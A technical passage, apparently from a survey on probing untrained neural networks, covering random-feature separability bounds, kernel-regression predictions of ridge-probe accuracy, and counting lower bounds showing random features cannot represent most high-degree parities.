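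This also gives a simpler bound than the theorem's. The two subspaces together span 2*r* dimensions, and a quadratic form in 2*r* variables has *r*(2*r* + 1) coefficients. The squares of that many random units are linearly independent with probability 1, so a readout can produce every quadratic form, including the one above. The table compares this count with Xu and colleagues' explicit formula, for subspaces at right angles and a 99% chance of success.

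| Dimension *r* of each class | Width from the formula | Width from counting coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 3 |
| 4 | 13,900 | 36 |
| 10 | 212,000 | 210 |
| 40 | 15 million | 3,240 |
| 120 | 440 million | 28,920 |

The first row includes XOR with inputs written as +1 and −1, because the four points then lie on two lines through the origin. The count does not depend on the angle between the subspaces, but the margin does, and a probe needs larger weights when the subspaces are close together.

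Xu and colleagues suggest that their theorem requires a width of about *r*³ = 10³ for image classes of dimension *r* ≈ 10. That figure omits the theorem's constants and logarithm, which make the required width about 200 times larger. They also state that a probe fitted to random features of *N* training examples will have perfect test accuracy with probability at least 1 − 1/*N*. The theorem does not prove this, because it shows only that a separating hyperplane exists, and a probe fitted to a finite sample may choose a different one.

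### Perfect probes before and after training

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues generated two classes on four-dimensional subspaces of a 16-dimensional space. They trained two networks on this data for 100 epochs (passes through the data), one with ReLU units and one with squared units, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. They fitted linear probes to both hidden layers at initialization and after every epoch, and repeated the experiment five times.

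Every probe had perfect accuracy at initialization and throughout training. This was certain in advance for the first layer of the squared network, because the layer has 128 units and the count requires only 36. The formula would require about 13,900 units, or more if the subspaces were not at right angles. There is no such count for ReLU units, so the ReLU result is more informative.

Xu and colleagues conclude that moving the weights away from their random values does not affect linear separability. But the data were so easy to classify that probes on the untrained network had no room to improve, so the experiment could have detected a loss of separability from training but not a gain.

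They also tested random layers on images, with widths from 32 to 4,096. The first test used vectors computed from CIFAR-10 photographs by a network trained to put each class near its own subspace. Probes on the random layer reached about 99% accuracy on both training and test images. However, the subspaces came from training, and the theorem's extension to more than two classes does not apply. The extension requires (*K* − 1)*r* to be less than half the input dimension. The inputs had 128 dimensions, so the limit was 64, but with *K* = 10 classes of dimension *r* ≈ 10, (*K* − 1)*r* was about 90.

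The second test used the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Accuracy was nearly perfect at widths of about 2,048 to 4,096 on both, although CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the required width depends little on the input dimension. But they report only training accuracy, on 10,000 images. With 4,096 weights for each of ten classes, a probe could probably fit random labels too, so the result does not show that the random layer separated the classes.

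### Widths used in practice

The general theorems do not cover the widths that people usually probe, except for inputs with very few dimensions. In Dirksen and colleagues' theorem with δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the factor multiplying *C*(α² + λ²) in the exponent is already about 3,200. They call the condition on the first layer "rather mild", but it includes a factor of (λ/δ)⁸, which is 6,561 here.

For classes on subspaces, the estimate of the required width depends on which bound we use. At a width of 4,096, the explicit formula covers subspaces of at most two dimensions, whereas the count covers up to 45 dimensions, or up to 19 at a width of 768. Between 40 and 80 directions account for 99% of the size of the data matrix for most Fashion MNIST classes, and between 60 and 120 for CIFAR-10. So the widths the count requires for simple images are close to practical ones, but the count applies only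 to squared units and to data that lie exactly on subspaces. In Xu and colleagues' synthetic tests, ReLU units needed noticeably greater widths than squared units.

These theorems give widths that are sufficient, so a narrower layer may still work. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) also derives widths below which separation is likely to fail. If the first layer has fewer units than the input has dimensions, its weight matrix maps some directions to zero. Two inputs that differ only in such a direction have identical activations, and if they belong to opposite classes, no probe on any later layer can separate them. The chance of this depends on how many directions lead from one class to the other, so classes that differ in only a few directions can remain separable after a narrow layer.

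Adding random layers does not reliably make up for a lack of width. In a short project report, *Separation Capacity of Randomly Initialized DNNs*, Cutuli, Miao and Zhu tested small random ReLU networks on points arranged in concentric rings, with 1,000 random draws for each setting. On rings in the plane, networks with one random layer had the highest average accuracy at every width. At widths of 33 and above, networks with two layers achieved perfect separation more often than those with one, but networks with three layers generally did worse than both.

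## Predicting probe accuracy from the kernel at initialization

The separability theorems give widths at which a perfect probe exists, but they do not estimate the score of a probe fitted to limited data. For probes fitted by ridge regression, another theory estimates this score from the kernel at initialization, the number of examples, the ridge penalty and the target.

### A ridge probe is kernel regression

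Let *h*(*x*) be the activations of a layer of width *M*, and let *k*(*x*, *y*) = *h*(*x*)·*h*(*y*)/*M* be its kernel. As the section on random features showed, a ridge probe's prediction for a new input *y* is a weighted sum over the *N* training examples, *c*₁*k*(*x*₁, *y*) + … + *c*_N*k*(*x*_N, *y*). The weights solve

(*K* + β*I*)*c* = *t*,

where *K* is the matrix of similarities between training examples, *I* is the identity matrix, *t* lists the target values and β is the ridge penalty. This procedure is kernel ridge regression. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, write out the same equivalence for regression on any network's activations.

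The equivalence is exact at every width, for both trained and untrained networks. A trained network's kernel depends on its whole training history, but the kernel of a wide untrained layer is close to an average over random weights, which depends only on the architecture and the weight distribution. We can therefore calculate how well a probe on a wide untrained network should do without creating the network.

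### Eigenfunctions of binary inputs

An eigenfunction of a kernel is a function φ for which the average of *k*(*x*, *x*′)φ(*x*′) over inputs *x*′ equals λφ(*x*), where λ is its eigenvalue. Each eigenfunction gives an input's position along one principal direction of the layer's activations, rescaled to have a mean square of 1. Its eigenvalue is the mean square of the activations along that direction, divided by the width *M*. Any target with a mean square of 1 is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients *v*ᵢ, plus a part the kernel cannot represent if some eigenvalues are zero. The share of the target's mean square that comes from eigenfunction *i* is *v*ᵢ².

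Suppose each input consists of 20 values of +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. For any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, as in a fully connected network, the eigenfunctions are products of some of the 20 values, such as *x*₃ or *x*₃*x*₇*x*₁₂. Simon, Dickens and colleagues use this fact in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) and note that each eigenvalue depends only on the degree, the number of values multiplied. The product of two values is −1 when they differ, so the degree-two functions are XOR targets.

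The eigenvalues are easy to work out for a wide layer of random cosine units, whose kernel is Gaussian. Let the weights have a standard deviation of 1/√20. Each position where *x* and *y* differ then multiplies the kernel by e^(−0.1) = 0.905, so the kernel is a product of 20 factors,

0.9524 + 0.0476 *xᵢyᵢ*.

Multiplying out the factors gives each product of *j* inputs the eigenvalue 0.9524^(20−*j*) × 0.0476^*j*. Each additional degree divides the eigenvalue by about 20.

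### Sharing out the examples

Simon and colleagues measure how well a probe learns a target *f* by the target's learnability, which is the average of *f*(*x*) times the probe's prediction over new inputs and training sets. For an eigenfunction, it lies between 0 (nothing learned) and 1 (fully learned). They prove that without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of uncorrelated targets add up to *N*. This is because the fitted function is a projection of the target onto an *N*-dimensional space of functions, and the learnabilities add up to the trace of that projection, which is *N*. With a ridge penalty, the total is smaller. A kernel can therefore do well on some targets only by doing badly on others.

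The eigenvalues determine the shares, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the number κ that solves *N* = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + β/κ.
2. Compute the learnability of each eigenfunction, *L*ᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).
3. Compute the overfitting factor *A* = *N*/(*N* − Σ *L*ᵢ²).
4. The expected squared error on new examples is *A* [Σ (1 − *L*ᵢ)² *v*ᵢ² + σ²], where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels.

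The number κ acts as a soft threshold. A probe learns eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above κ and misses those with eigenvalues well below it. More examples lower κ, and a larger ridge penalty raises it.

The rule for the total is exact, but the four steps are an approximation. Simon and colleagues derive them by treating the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, and describe the derivation as non-rigorous. The steps also assume squared error, while many probes use a softmax loss, though Simon and colleagues cite later work that extends the approach to other convex losses.

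### Twenty inputs and 1,000 examples

With 1,000 examples and no ridge penalty, the first step gives κ ≈ 0.000051 for the cosine layer, and the overfitting factor is 1.86. The table shows results for targets that are a single eigenfunction, without label noise.

| Degree | Number of functions | Eigenvalue | Learnability | Squared error | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.019 | 0.997 | 0.00001 | 100% |
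| 2 | 190 | 0.00094 | 0.948 | 0.005 | 100% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.000047 | 0.479 | 0.51 | 84% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.0000023 | 0.044 | 1.70 | 52% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.00000012 | 0.002 | 1.85 | 50% |

To compute the accuracies, we take the sign of the prediction as the label and assume the random part of the prediction is Gaussian. A target that always equals ±1 has a mean square of 1, so a mean squared error of 0.51 corresponds to an R² of 0.49. The error for degree four corresponds to an R² of −0.70, which is worse than always predicting zero. A strongly negative R² from an untrained network is not necessarily a bug, because an unpenalised probe fits the training labels with the wrong functions.

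The 1,140 cubic functions take up 546 of the 1,000 units of learnability, more than any other degree, and none of them is fully learned. Each extra example adds about five times as much to the learnability of a cubic function as to that of a quadratic one, because the gain is proportional to *L*(1 − *L*), which is greatest for half-learned functions.

Most targets combine terms of several degrees. For example, the majority vote of three inputs equals ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃), so a quarter of its mean square comes from the cubic term and the rest from the linear terms. Its predicted R² is 0.87, but its predicted accuracy is above 99% because the linear part alone has the right sign.

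A probe trained on very few examples can have a higher error than one trained on none. According to Simon and colleagues, the first few examples raise the error for every eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is below Σλᵢ²/(2(Σλᵢ + β)). That threshold is 0.075 here, so the error initially rises for every target except a constant. A probe with an unpenalised offset would avoid much of this increase, because most of the early error comes from poor estimates of the average label.

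### When width is scarcer than examples

The calculation so far applies to a layer so wide that only the number of examples, *N*, matters. If the layer's width *M* is smaller than *N*, an unpenalised probe projects the target onto the *M*-dimensional space of functions it can compute, so the learnabilities add up to *M* instead of *N*.

With 1,000 units and unlimited examples, κ is the same as with 1,000 examples and unlimited units. The error now equals one minus the learnability, so a probe reaches an R² of 0.95 on a quadratic target, 0.48 on a cubic one and 0.04 on a quartic one.

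Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Andrea Montanari proved a sharper version for large input dimensions *d*, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari cover in their lectures. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions and the smaller of *N* and *M* is well between *d*^ℓ and *d*^(ℓ+1), the readout learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ and almost nothing of the rest. For *d* = 20, 1,000 is between 20² = 400 and 20³ = 8,000, so by this rule too the readout should learn only up to quadratic functions. The half-learned cubics show how gradual the transition is at small *d*. For 784 evenly spread pixels, a layer would need several hundred thousand units to go beyond linear functions. Real images vary mainly along far fewer directions, so this result is a poor guide to MNIST.

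Two other results describe layers of intermediate width. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) proves that the average prediction over random draws of the features approaches that of kernel regression with a larger ridge penalty, so a narrow layer behaves somewhat like a wide one with extra regularisation. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) gives a formula for the test error in terms of the number of examples *N* and the number of features *M*, which reduces to the kernel result as *M* grows. The formula implies that, with a well-chosen ridge penalty, more examples and more features both reduce test error.

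Without a ridge penalty, a regression probe's test error can rise as training examples are added. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (Holzmüller, 2020) proves that, with *N* examples and *M* units, label noise of variance σ² adds at least σ²*N*/(*M* + 1 − *N*) to the test error when *M* ≥ *N*, and at least σ²*M*/(*N* + 1 − *M*) when *M* ≤ *N*. For a layer of 768 units, the bound is 768σ² with 768 examples, about σ² with 1,536 and 0.11σ² with 7,680. It covers random deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU, provided the inputs have a continuous distribution. Because the bound does not depend on what the features encode, a regression probe's poor performance when *N* is close to *M* may have nothing to do with the network. A modest ridge penalty removes this peak in test error.

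### Changing the network and the probe

The same calculation predicts how other settings affect probe accuracy. Each row of this table changes the worked example in one way, and the last two rows assume unlimited examples.

| Setting | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100% | 100% | 84% | 52% |
| 100 examples | 100% | 72% | 51% | 50% |
| 10,000 examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
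| Ridge penalty β = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 51% |
| Weights 4.5 times larger | 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| Width 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| Width 100 | 100% | 73% | 56% | 51% |

Weight scale has the largest effect. With weights of standard deviation 1, each additional degree divides the eigenvalue by only about 1.3 instead of 20, so the 1,000 units of learnability are spread over about a million functions. The probe still fits all its training examples, but it scores only 60% on a target that is just one of the inputs. For ReLU layers without offsets, however, scaling all the weights multiplies the kernel by a constant, which has the same effect as changing the ridge penalty.

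Some eigenvalues are exactly zero. The ReLU of *z* equals *z*/2 + |*z*|/2, so a readout from one ReLU layer without offsets can compute only a linear function plus an even one, which has the same value at *x* and −*x*. The product of three inputs is odd and uncorrelated with every linear function, so its learnability is zero at every width and sample size. A second random ReLU layer gives this product a small positive eigenvalue.

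Depth otherwise tends to lower probe accuracy in plain ReLU networks, because all similarities between inputs drift towards 1. The constant function therefore takes a growing share of the kernel, and the combined share of all other eigenfunctions falls from about 0.68 after one layer to 0.13 after ten. With the same ridge penalty, a probe on the tenth layer behaves as if its penalty were about five times larger than that of a probe on the first. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) derives the test error of a ridge readout on several stacked random layers when the labels come from a random network of the same architecture.

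### Kernel-target alignment

Kernel-target alignment condenses the match between a kernel and a target into one number. For labels *t* on a set of examples with similarity matrix *K*, it is

*t*ᵀ*Kt* / (‖*K*‖ ‖*t*‖²),

where ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is the cosine similarity between *K* and the matrix of products of labels. With many examples, it approaches Σλᵢ*v*ᵢ²/√(Σλᵢ²), so it is high when the target lies on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

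In the worked example, the alignment is 0.049 for a linear target and 0.002 for a quadratic one. Alignment ranks targets correctly, but it doesn't account for sample size. A probe on the cosine layer reaches 72% accuracy on the quadratic target with 100 examples and 100% with 1,000, although the alignment is the same in both cases.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tracks alignment and linear probe accuracy while networks train. It uses the kernel of gradients with respect to the last layer's weights. This kernel is the inner product of the activations that feed into that layer, so a linear probe on those activations uses the same kernel.

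Training improves probe scores mainly through alignment. Canatar and colleagues used ridge regression on network activations to predict recordings from visual cortex. They combined the eigenvalues of a trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the alignment coefficients *v*ᵢ² of an untrained copy, and vice versa. For the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, error was low with the trained network's coefficients, whichever network the eigenvalues came from. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, training made little difference to the error.

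Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, reach the same conclusion from learning curves. They model the test error of ridge regression on *N* examples as proportional to *N*^(−α), and predict α from how fast the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients fall off. The pretrained networks had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The last column shows how much the error falls when the number of examples doubles, calculated from the measured exponent.

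| Dataset | Network | Predicted α | Measured α | Fall in error per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Untrained | 0.195 | 0.166 | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pretrained | 0.204 | 0.188 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Untrained | 0.066 | 0.059 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained | 0.181 | 0.162 | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | Untrained | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 0.128 | 0.124 | 8% |

On all three datasets, the pretrained network's eigenvalues fell off more slowly than the untrained network's. This by itself would make learning slower, but better alignment with the target more than made up for it. The benefit of pretraining also depends heavily on the target. On Fashion-MNIST, an untrained network learns from extra data almost as efficiently as a pretrained one, while on CIFAR-100 extra data barely improves it.

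### Random features on ImageNet

Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, measured how much an untrained architecture's kernel helps on harder images. Each of their features was the single output of a separate, randomly initialised ResNet-18. A linear classifier on 4,096 such features classified 10.3% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 3.4% for a linear classifier on the roughly 150,000 raw pixel values and 0.1% for guessing.

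Each feature comes from a separate network, whereas a linear probe uses the activations of one hidden layer. The two kernels are still closely related. A network's output is a random weighted sum of its last hidden activations, so the product of its outputs on two inputs, averaged over networks, is proportional to the average inner product of the activations for those inputs. Amid and colleagues in effect tested the average kernel of the last hidden layer, with many more features than its 512 units.

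Increasing the number of features nearly eightfold, to 31,568, raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, to 12.2%. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, far more than the number of features, so accuracy should rise as features are added. The small size of the gain suggests that much of the target lies on eigenfunctions with very small eigenvalues. A two-layer network on the same features reached 15.2%, still far from the roughly 70% of a fully trained ResNet-18.

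Amid and colleagues also varied the architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 3,072 features, equal to the number of input values. Features from every nonlinear architecture beat the raw pixels, while a random linear projection only matched them. A small convolutional network did best, and larger ResNets did worse than smaller ones. Widening a fully connected network helped slightly, but deepening it did not. The architectures ranked in roughly the same order as the number of features changed, which fits the idea that each architecture has its own kernel. But they did not calculate eigenvalues, so their results agree with the theory only qualitatively.

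### The kernel as a null model

These calculations use the kernel at initialization as an analytic null model, which predicts the score a probe would get if the network had learned nothing. For a real dataset, a researcher would compute the architecture's average kernel for every pair of labelled inputs and run kernel regression with the probe's training split and ridge penalty. Unlike scores from sampled untrained copies, the result does not vary with the random seed. Comparing it with the trained network's score would show how much training added.

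Running the regression directly is safer than estimating eigenvalues first. Wei and colleagues found that eigenvalues estimated from a sample approach their true values slowly when there are many more features than examples. The analytic kernel describes a very wide layer, so a probe on 768 units may do worse than the kernel predicts. For a block-randomised network, the kernel must take the trained embeddings as its input, so it measures only what the random blocks add.

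### Tests against measured scores

Several studies have compared the theory with measured errors, but none quite tests this null model. Canatar and colleagues came closest to ordinary probing. They fitted ridge regression from 516 layers of 32 trained networks to the cortical recordings, using 60% of the images. Across layers, the formula's predictions matched the measured errors with an R² of 0.97 for the visual areas V4 and inferior temporal cortex, and 0.90 for V1 and V2, where there were only 135 images.

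The match confirms the formula but is not a forecast, because Canatar and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors and coefficients from the full dataset, including the held-out recordings. Wei and colleagues call this type of formula "omniscient" because it requires the true eigenvalues and the true target.

Wei and colleagues instead estimated test error from training data alone. Their method, generalized cross-validation, divides the training error by the square of the average of β/(β + *e*ᵢ), where the *e*ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the training examples' similarity matrix. For an untrained ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, the estimates had a correlation of 0.996 with the test errors across sample sizes and ridge penalties. An estimate based only on the eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.08. One based on the size of the fitted weights had a correlation of −0.58, because the weights grew as test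 error fell. Bounds that depend on the size of the weights, like the kitchen sinks theorem's, therefore poorly predict how scores change with sample size.

The features in that test were the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights, not hidden activations, so they correspond to a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Wei and colleagues also ran the comparison on last-layer activations, which are what a probe reads. But generalized cross-validation still starts from the training error of a fitted model, so it does not predict a score from the architecture alone.

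Simon and colleagues tested their formulas on products of binary inputs and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found good agreement with both kernel regression and trained networks of width 500. In one experiment the agreement held down to a width of 20. They too used the neural tangent kernel and trained all the layers. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) used the signs of that kernel's eigenfunctions as targets. Validation accuracy fell steadily as the eigenvalue fell, for both fully trained networks and their linear approximations.

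No published study appears to have predicted a linear probe's held-out score from the average kernel of an untrained network's hidden layer and compared the prediction with probes on sampled networks. Kutluozen and colleagues came close in a simulation, but they predicted only the limit at large width, not how the score changes with width. The test would be easy for fully connected networks on images, where the kernel has a simple formula. It would be harder for transformers, because attention makes the kernel depend on every pair of tokens in the two texts being compared.

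## Functions that random features cannot represent efficiently

In the worked example with 20 binary inputs, a probe on random cosine units learned products of one or two inputs almost completely but barely learned products of four. A layer with other weights or another activation function would have different eigenvalues. But no layer of practical width lets a linear probe learn most products of many inputs, because these products far outnumber the units. A short counting argument proves this for any set of features, even with unlimited training examples.

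### Parity and degree

The products of inputs in that example are called parities. There are *n* inputs, each +1 or −1, and all combinations are again equally likely. The parity of a subset of the inputs is −1 when an odd number of them are −1, and +1 otherwise. Each subset has its own parity, so there are 2ⁿ parities, including the constant 1 for the empty subset.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. In their product, every input that belongs to both subsets is squared and drops out, leaving the parity of the remaining inputs, which averages zero. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that, in a search for an unknown parity of ten inputs, a guess that contains nine of them therefore predicts the labels no better than a guess that contains none.

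There are as many parities as possible inputs, so every function of the inputs is a weighted sum of parities. The degree of a function is the size of the largest subset whose parity has a non-zero weight in that sum. For example, the majority vote of three inputs has degree 3.

### The counting bound

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) proves a limit on how many targets a linear probe on any *D* features of the input, random or not, can predict well, even with the best possible readout weights. Hsu traces the argument to a 1993 paper by Andrew Barron.

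The functions that a readout can compute form a space of *r* dimensions, where *r* is at most *D*. Choose functions *u*₁ to *u*ᵣ that span this space, each with a mean square of 1 and all uncorrelated with one another. Write ⟨*u*, *f*⟩ for the average of *u*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all inputs. For a target *f* with a mean square of 1, the best readout is the projection of *f* onto the space, and the share of *f* that it explains is

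⟨*u*₁, *f*⟩² + … + ⟨*u*ᵣ, *f*⟩².

For *N* uncorrelated targets *f*₁ to *f*_N, each with a mean square of 1, the total of their shares is a sum over all pairs of a function *u* and a target *f*, so we can sum over the targets first. For each *u*, the sum ⟨*u*, *f*₁⟩² + … + ⟨*u*, *f*_N⟩² is the share of *u* that the targets explain, which is at most 1. There are *r* such functions, so the *N* shares add up to at most *r*, and therefore to at most *D*, and their average is at most *D*/*N*.

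For parities of at least one input, the share equals the probe's R², because these parities have mean zero. Adding an offset to the probe does not raise the limit, because a constant is uncorrelated with all these parities.

The targets do not have to be exactly uncorrelated. Hsu's general version divides the required number of features by 1 plus the square root of the summed squared correlations over all ordered pairs of targets. If every two of 100 targets have a correlation of 0.01, the requirement falls by about half.

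### Twenty inputs and 4,096 features

With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 parities, so 4,096 features can explain on average at most 4,096/1,048,576 = 0.39% of a parity's variance. For the 184,756 parities of degree 10, the average is at most 4,096/184,756 = 2.2%. There are only 190 parities of degree two, fewer than the number of features, so the bound does not limit how well the features can fit them.

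The last column of the table estimates what a layer of 4,096 random cosine units would achieve with unlimited training examples and the weight scale from the previous section's worked example.

| Degree | Number of parities | Upper limit on average R² | Estimated R² for the cosine layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | no limit | 99.7% |
| 3 | 1,140 | no limit | 94% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 85% | 44% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 26% | 4% |
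| 6 | 38,760 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 2.2% | 0.000001% |

The cosine layer is far below the limit at high degrees because nearly all of its capacity goes to degrees three to five. With the larger weights from the previous section's comparison, the estimated R² rises to about 0.3% for a degree-10 parity but falls to about 4% for a single input. Changing the layer only redistributes the total capacity of 4,096 among targets.

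### Averages and particular targets

The bound concerns an average, so it does not show that any particular parity is hard. If one of the units happened to compute the product of the first ten inputs, a probe could read that parity perfectly. But under the bound, at most 4,096 parities can have an R² of 1, and fewer than 8,192 (4.4% of the degree-10 parities) can have an R² above one half.

Symmetry gives a limit for individual targets. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) uses it to turn the counting argument into a bound for one explicit function, and the same idea works for parities. If a layer's weights are drawn independently from one distribution, swapping two inputs does not change the layer's distribution. Every degree-10 parity therefore has the same expected R² over draws of the weights, and that value is at most 2.2%. For any parity fixed in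 advance, the probability that a random layer explains more than half of its variance is at most 4.4%.

High-degree parities are simple in some respects. For example, solving linear equations modulo 2 is usually enough to identify a parity of 20 inputs from about 25 random examples. The difficulty comes from using a weighted sum of features chosen without knowledge of the target.

### A single ReLU neuron

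Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a similar limit for a less artificial target than parities, the output of one ReLU neuron, max(0, *w*\*·*x* + *b*\*). The input *x* consists of *d* independent standard normal values. The features can be almost any functions of the input, including the activations of a deep untrained network, as long as their distribution does not depend on *w*\* and their size is not exponential in *d*.

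For sufficiently large *d*, there is a weight vector *w*\* of length *d*³ and an offset *b*\* of size at most 6*d*⁴ + 1 for which the following holds with high probability. If a readout with weights *u*₁ to *u*ᵣ has a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then

*r* · max |*u*ᵢ| ≥ exp(*cd*)/(200*d*⁴),

where *c* is a positive constant. So the number of features or the largest readout weight must grow exponentially with *d*. (The paper's introduction gives the length of *w*\* as *d*², but the theorems use *d*³.) If the features depend on the input only through a random first layer, as in an ordinary untrained network, the result holds for every direction of *w*\*.

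The proof uses a wave, a function that oscillates many times along one direction *w* and is constant in all others. Yehudai and Shamir build it from 6*d*² + 1 ReLU neurons that share the direction and differ in their offsets. For a random direction, the wave's correlation with any fixed function is exponentially small on average. The random features are therefore almost uncorrelated with the wave, and a weighted sum of them can match it only with exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. At least one of the wave's neurons must also be hard to approximate, because if the features could approximate all of them well, they could also approximate the wave.

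According to earlier results that Yehudai and Shamir cite, gradient descent works well for training a single neuron to imitate another in this setting, though most of those results ignore the offset. The trained neuron turns towards *w*\*, while random features keep their original directions. Yehudai and Shamir conclude that random features cannot fully explain why neural networks learn.

The theorem is only a weak constraint on probing because it rules out only very precise approximations. With *d* = 20, *w*\*·*x* has a standard deviation of 8,000, while a mean squared error of 1/50 corresponds to a typical error of 0.14. A probe can score well with much larger errors. For a neuron with no offset, a linear function of the input explains 73% of the variance, and adding a quadratic term raises this to 97%. If an offset makes the neuron active on only about 2% of inputs, the best linear function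 explains 9%.

Yehudai and Shamir also prove that wide networks can learn low-degree polynomials, by showing that gradient descent does at least about as well as a readout on the random initial features. The width they prove sufficient contains the factor (12*d*)^(12*k*²) for degree *k* and *d* inputs, which is about 10¹¹⁴ for quadratic functions of 20 inputs. The spectral estimate in the previous section gave an R² of 0.95 for a quadratic target at a width of 1,000, so their bound is far too loose to indicate how wide a network a probe needs.

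### Approximate and random representations

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that their condition on the readout weights was unnecessary. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) strengthened their bound and answered a question they had left open, using a method that does not restrict the weights.

The method starts from the dimension complexity of a class of targets, which is the smallest number of features from which linear readouts can compute every target in the class exactly. Kamath and colleagues relax this to probabilistic dimension complexity, the smallest number of random features such that, for each target, the best readout's expected error, averaged over draws of the features, is at most ε.

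If the loss is half the squared error and all inputs are equally likely, a probe needs at least (1 − 2ε)2ⁿ features to fit the class of all parities of *n* inputs, where 1 − 2ε is the R² it must reach on average. An R² of 0.5 on every parity of 20 inputs therefore takes at least 524,288 features, which agrees with the counting bound. For correlated targets, Kamath and colleagues use the statistical query dimension, the largest *t* for which the class contains *t* targets whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/(2*t*). They prove that the number of features must be at least (1 − 4ε) times this dimension.

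Allowing a small error can greatly reduce the number of features needed. Kamath and colleagues describe a class of 2ⁿ targets that takes at least 2^Ω(*n*^(1/4)) features to represent exactly. With a classification error of ε, on the order of *n*⁴/ε random features are enough. So a proof that no probe can represent a class exactly does not show that probes on random features will score badly.

These lower bounds apply to squared error, but many probing studies report accuracy. A readout can have the correct sign on every input and still have an R² well below 1, as the linear part of the majority vote does. Kamath and colleagues write that proving a strong bound for classification error by the same technique would settle a long-standing question in circuit complexity, so such a bound seems much harder to obtain. The small R² values for high-degree parities make high accuracy unlikely for a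 typical random layer, but the theorems do not exclude it.

The distribution of the inputs also matters. If each input is +1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, a linear function of the inputs explains 14% of the variance of a product of three of them, compared with none when both values are equally likely. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) prove that if gradient descent can learn every target in a class under every input distribution, then random features can approximate most of those targets. The number of features is polynomial in the number of training steps, the number of network parameters and the precision of the gradients.

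They interpret this as a limitation of gradient descent, since random features can represent few classes of targets. A trained network can then do much better than random features on most targets in a class only when the inputs are favourable. The theorem does not imply that an untrained copy of the network would do well, because the theorem's random features come from a distribution that may depend on the class of targets.

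### Trained networks and sparse parities

Barak and colleagues tested how well training overcomes the counting bound on sparse parities, where only *k* of the *n* inputs matter and the network has to discover which. They trained 15 main configurations of small networks on 10, 20 or 30 inputs with *k* between 2 and 4, using many batch sizes, three loss functions and three kinds of random initial weights. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least 20% of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. A simplified transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

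One configuration had ten hidden ReLU units. There are 27,405 parities of degree four on 30 inputs, so ten fixed features can explain at most 0.04% of the variance of such a parity, averaged over all of them. The trained network solved the task because training changed its ten features to suit the target. Its output is a linear readout of those units, so a linear probe on them could also solve the task perfectly.

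The counting bound still applies to the trained layer for targets that played no part in training. If we fitted a probe to the same ten units for another degree-four parity chosen at random, the expected R² would again be at most 0.04%. Training made one parity and any related functions readable, but left nearly all the other parities as hard to read as before.

For most of training, test error stayed near chance, and then it fell quickly. Barak and colleagues argue that the networks were making gradual progress during this plateau, not searching at random. In a million runs of one setting, none succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search would have done so in some runs. Their analysis shows that the gradient is slightly stronger for the weights on relevant inputs, and that this difference builds up long before it affects the error.

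Training also has limits. The number of training steps needed to learn a parity of *k* out of *n* inputs grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, and the growth became worse for larger *n*. Learning algorithms that rely on approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent largely does, need on the order of *n*ᵏ queries. A parity of ten out of 20 inputs would therefore probably be hard for probes on both trained and untrained networks.

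### How the encoding changes the degree

The degree of a target function depends on how its input is encoded. If three bits encode a whole number from 0 to 7, the parity of those bits has degree 3. A one-hot code instead uses eight inputs, one for each number, and sets the input for the current number to 1 and the rest to 0. A linear probe can then compute any function of the number by using the desired output for each number as the weight on its input, so computing the parity requires no nonlinear layer.

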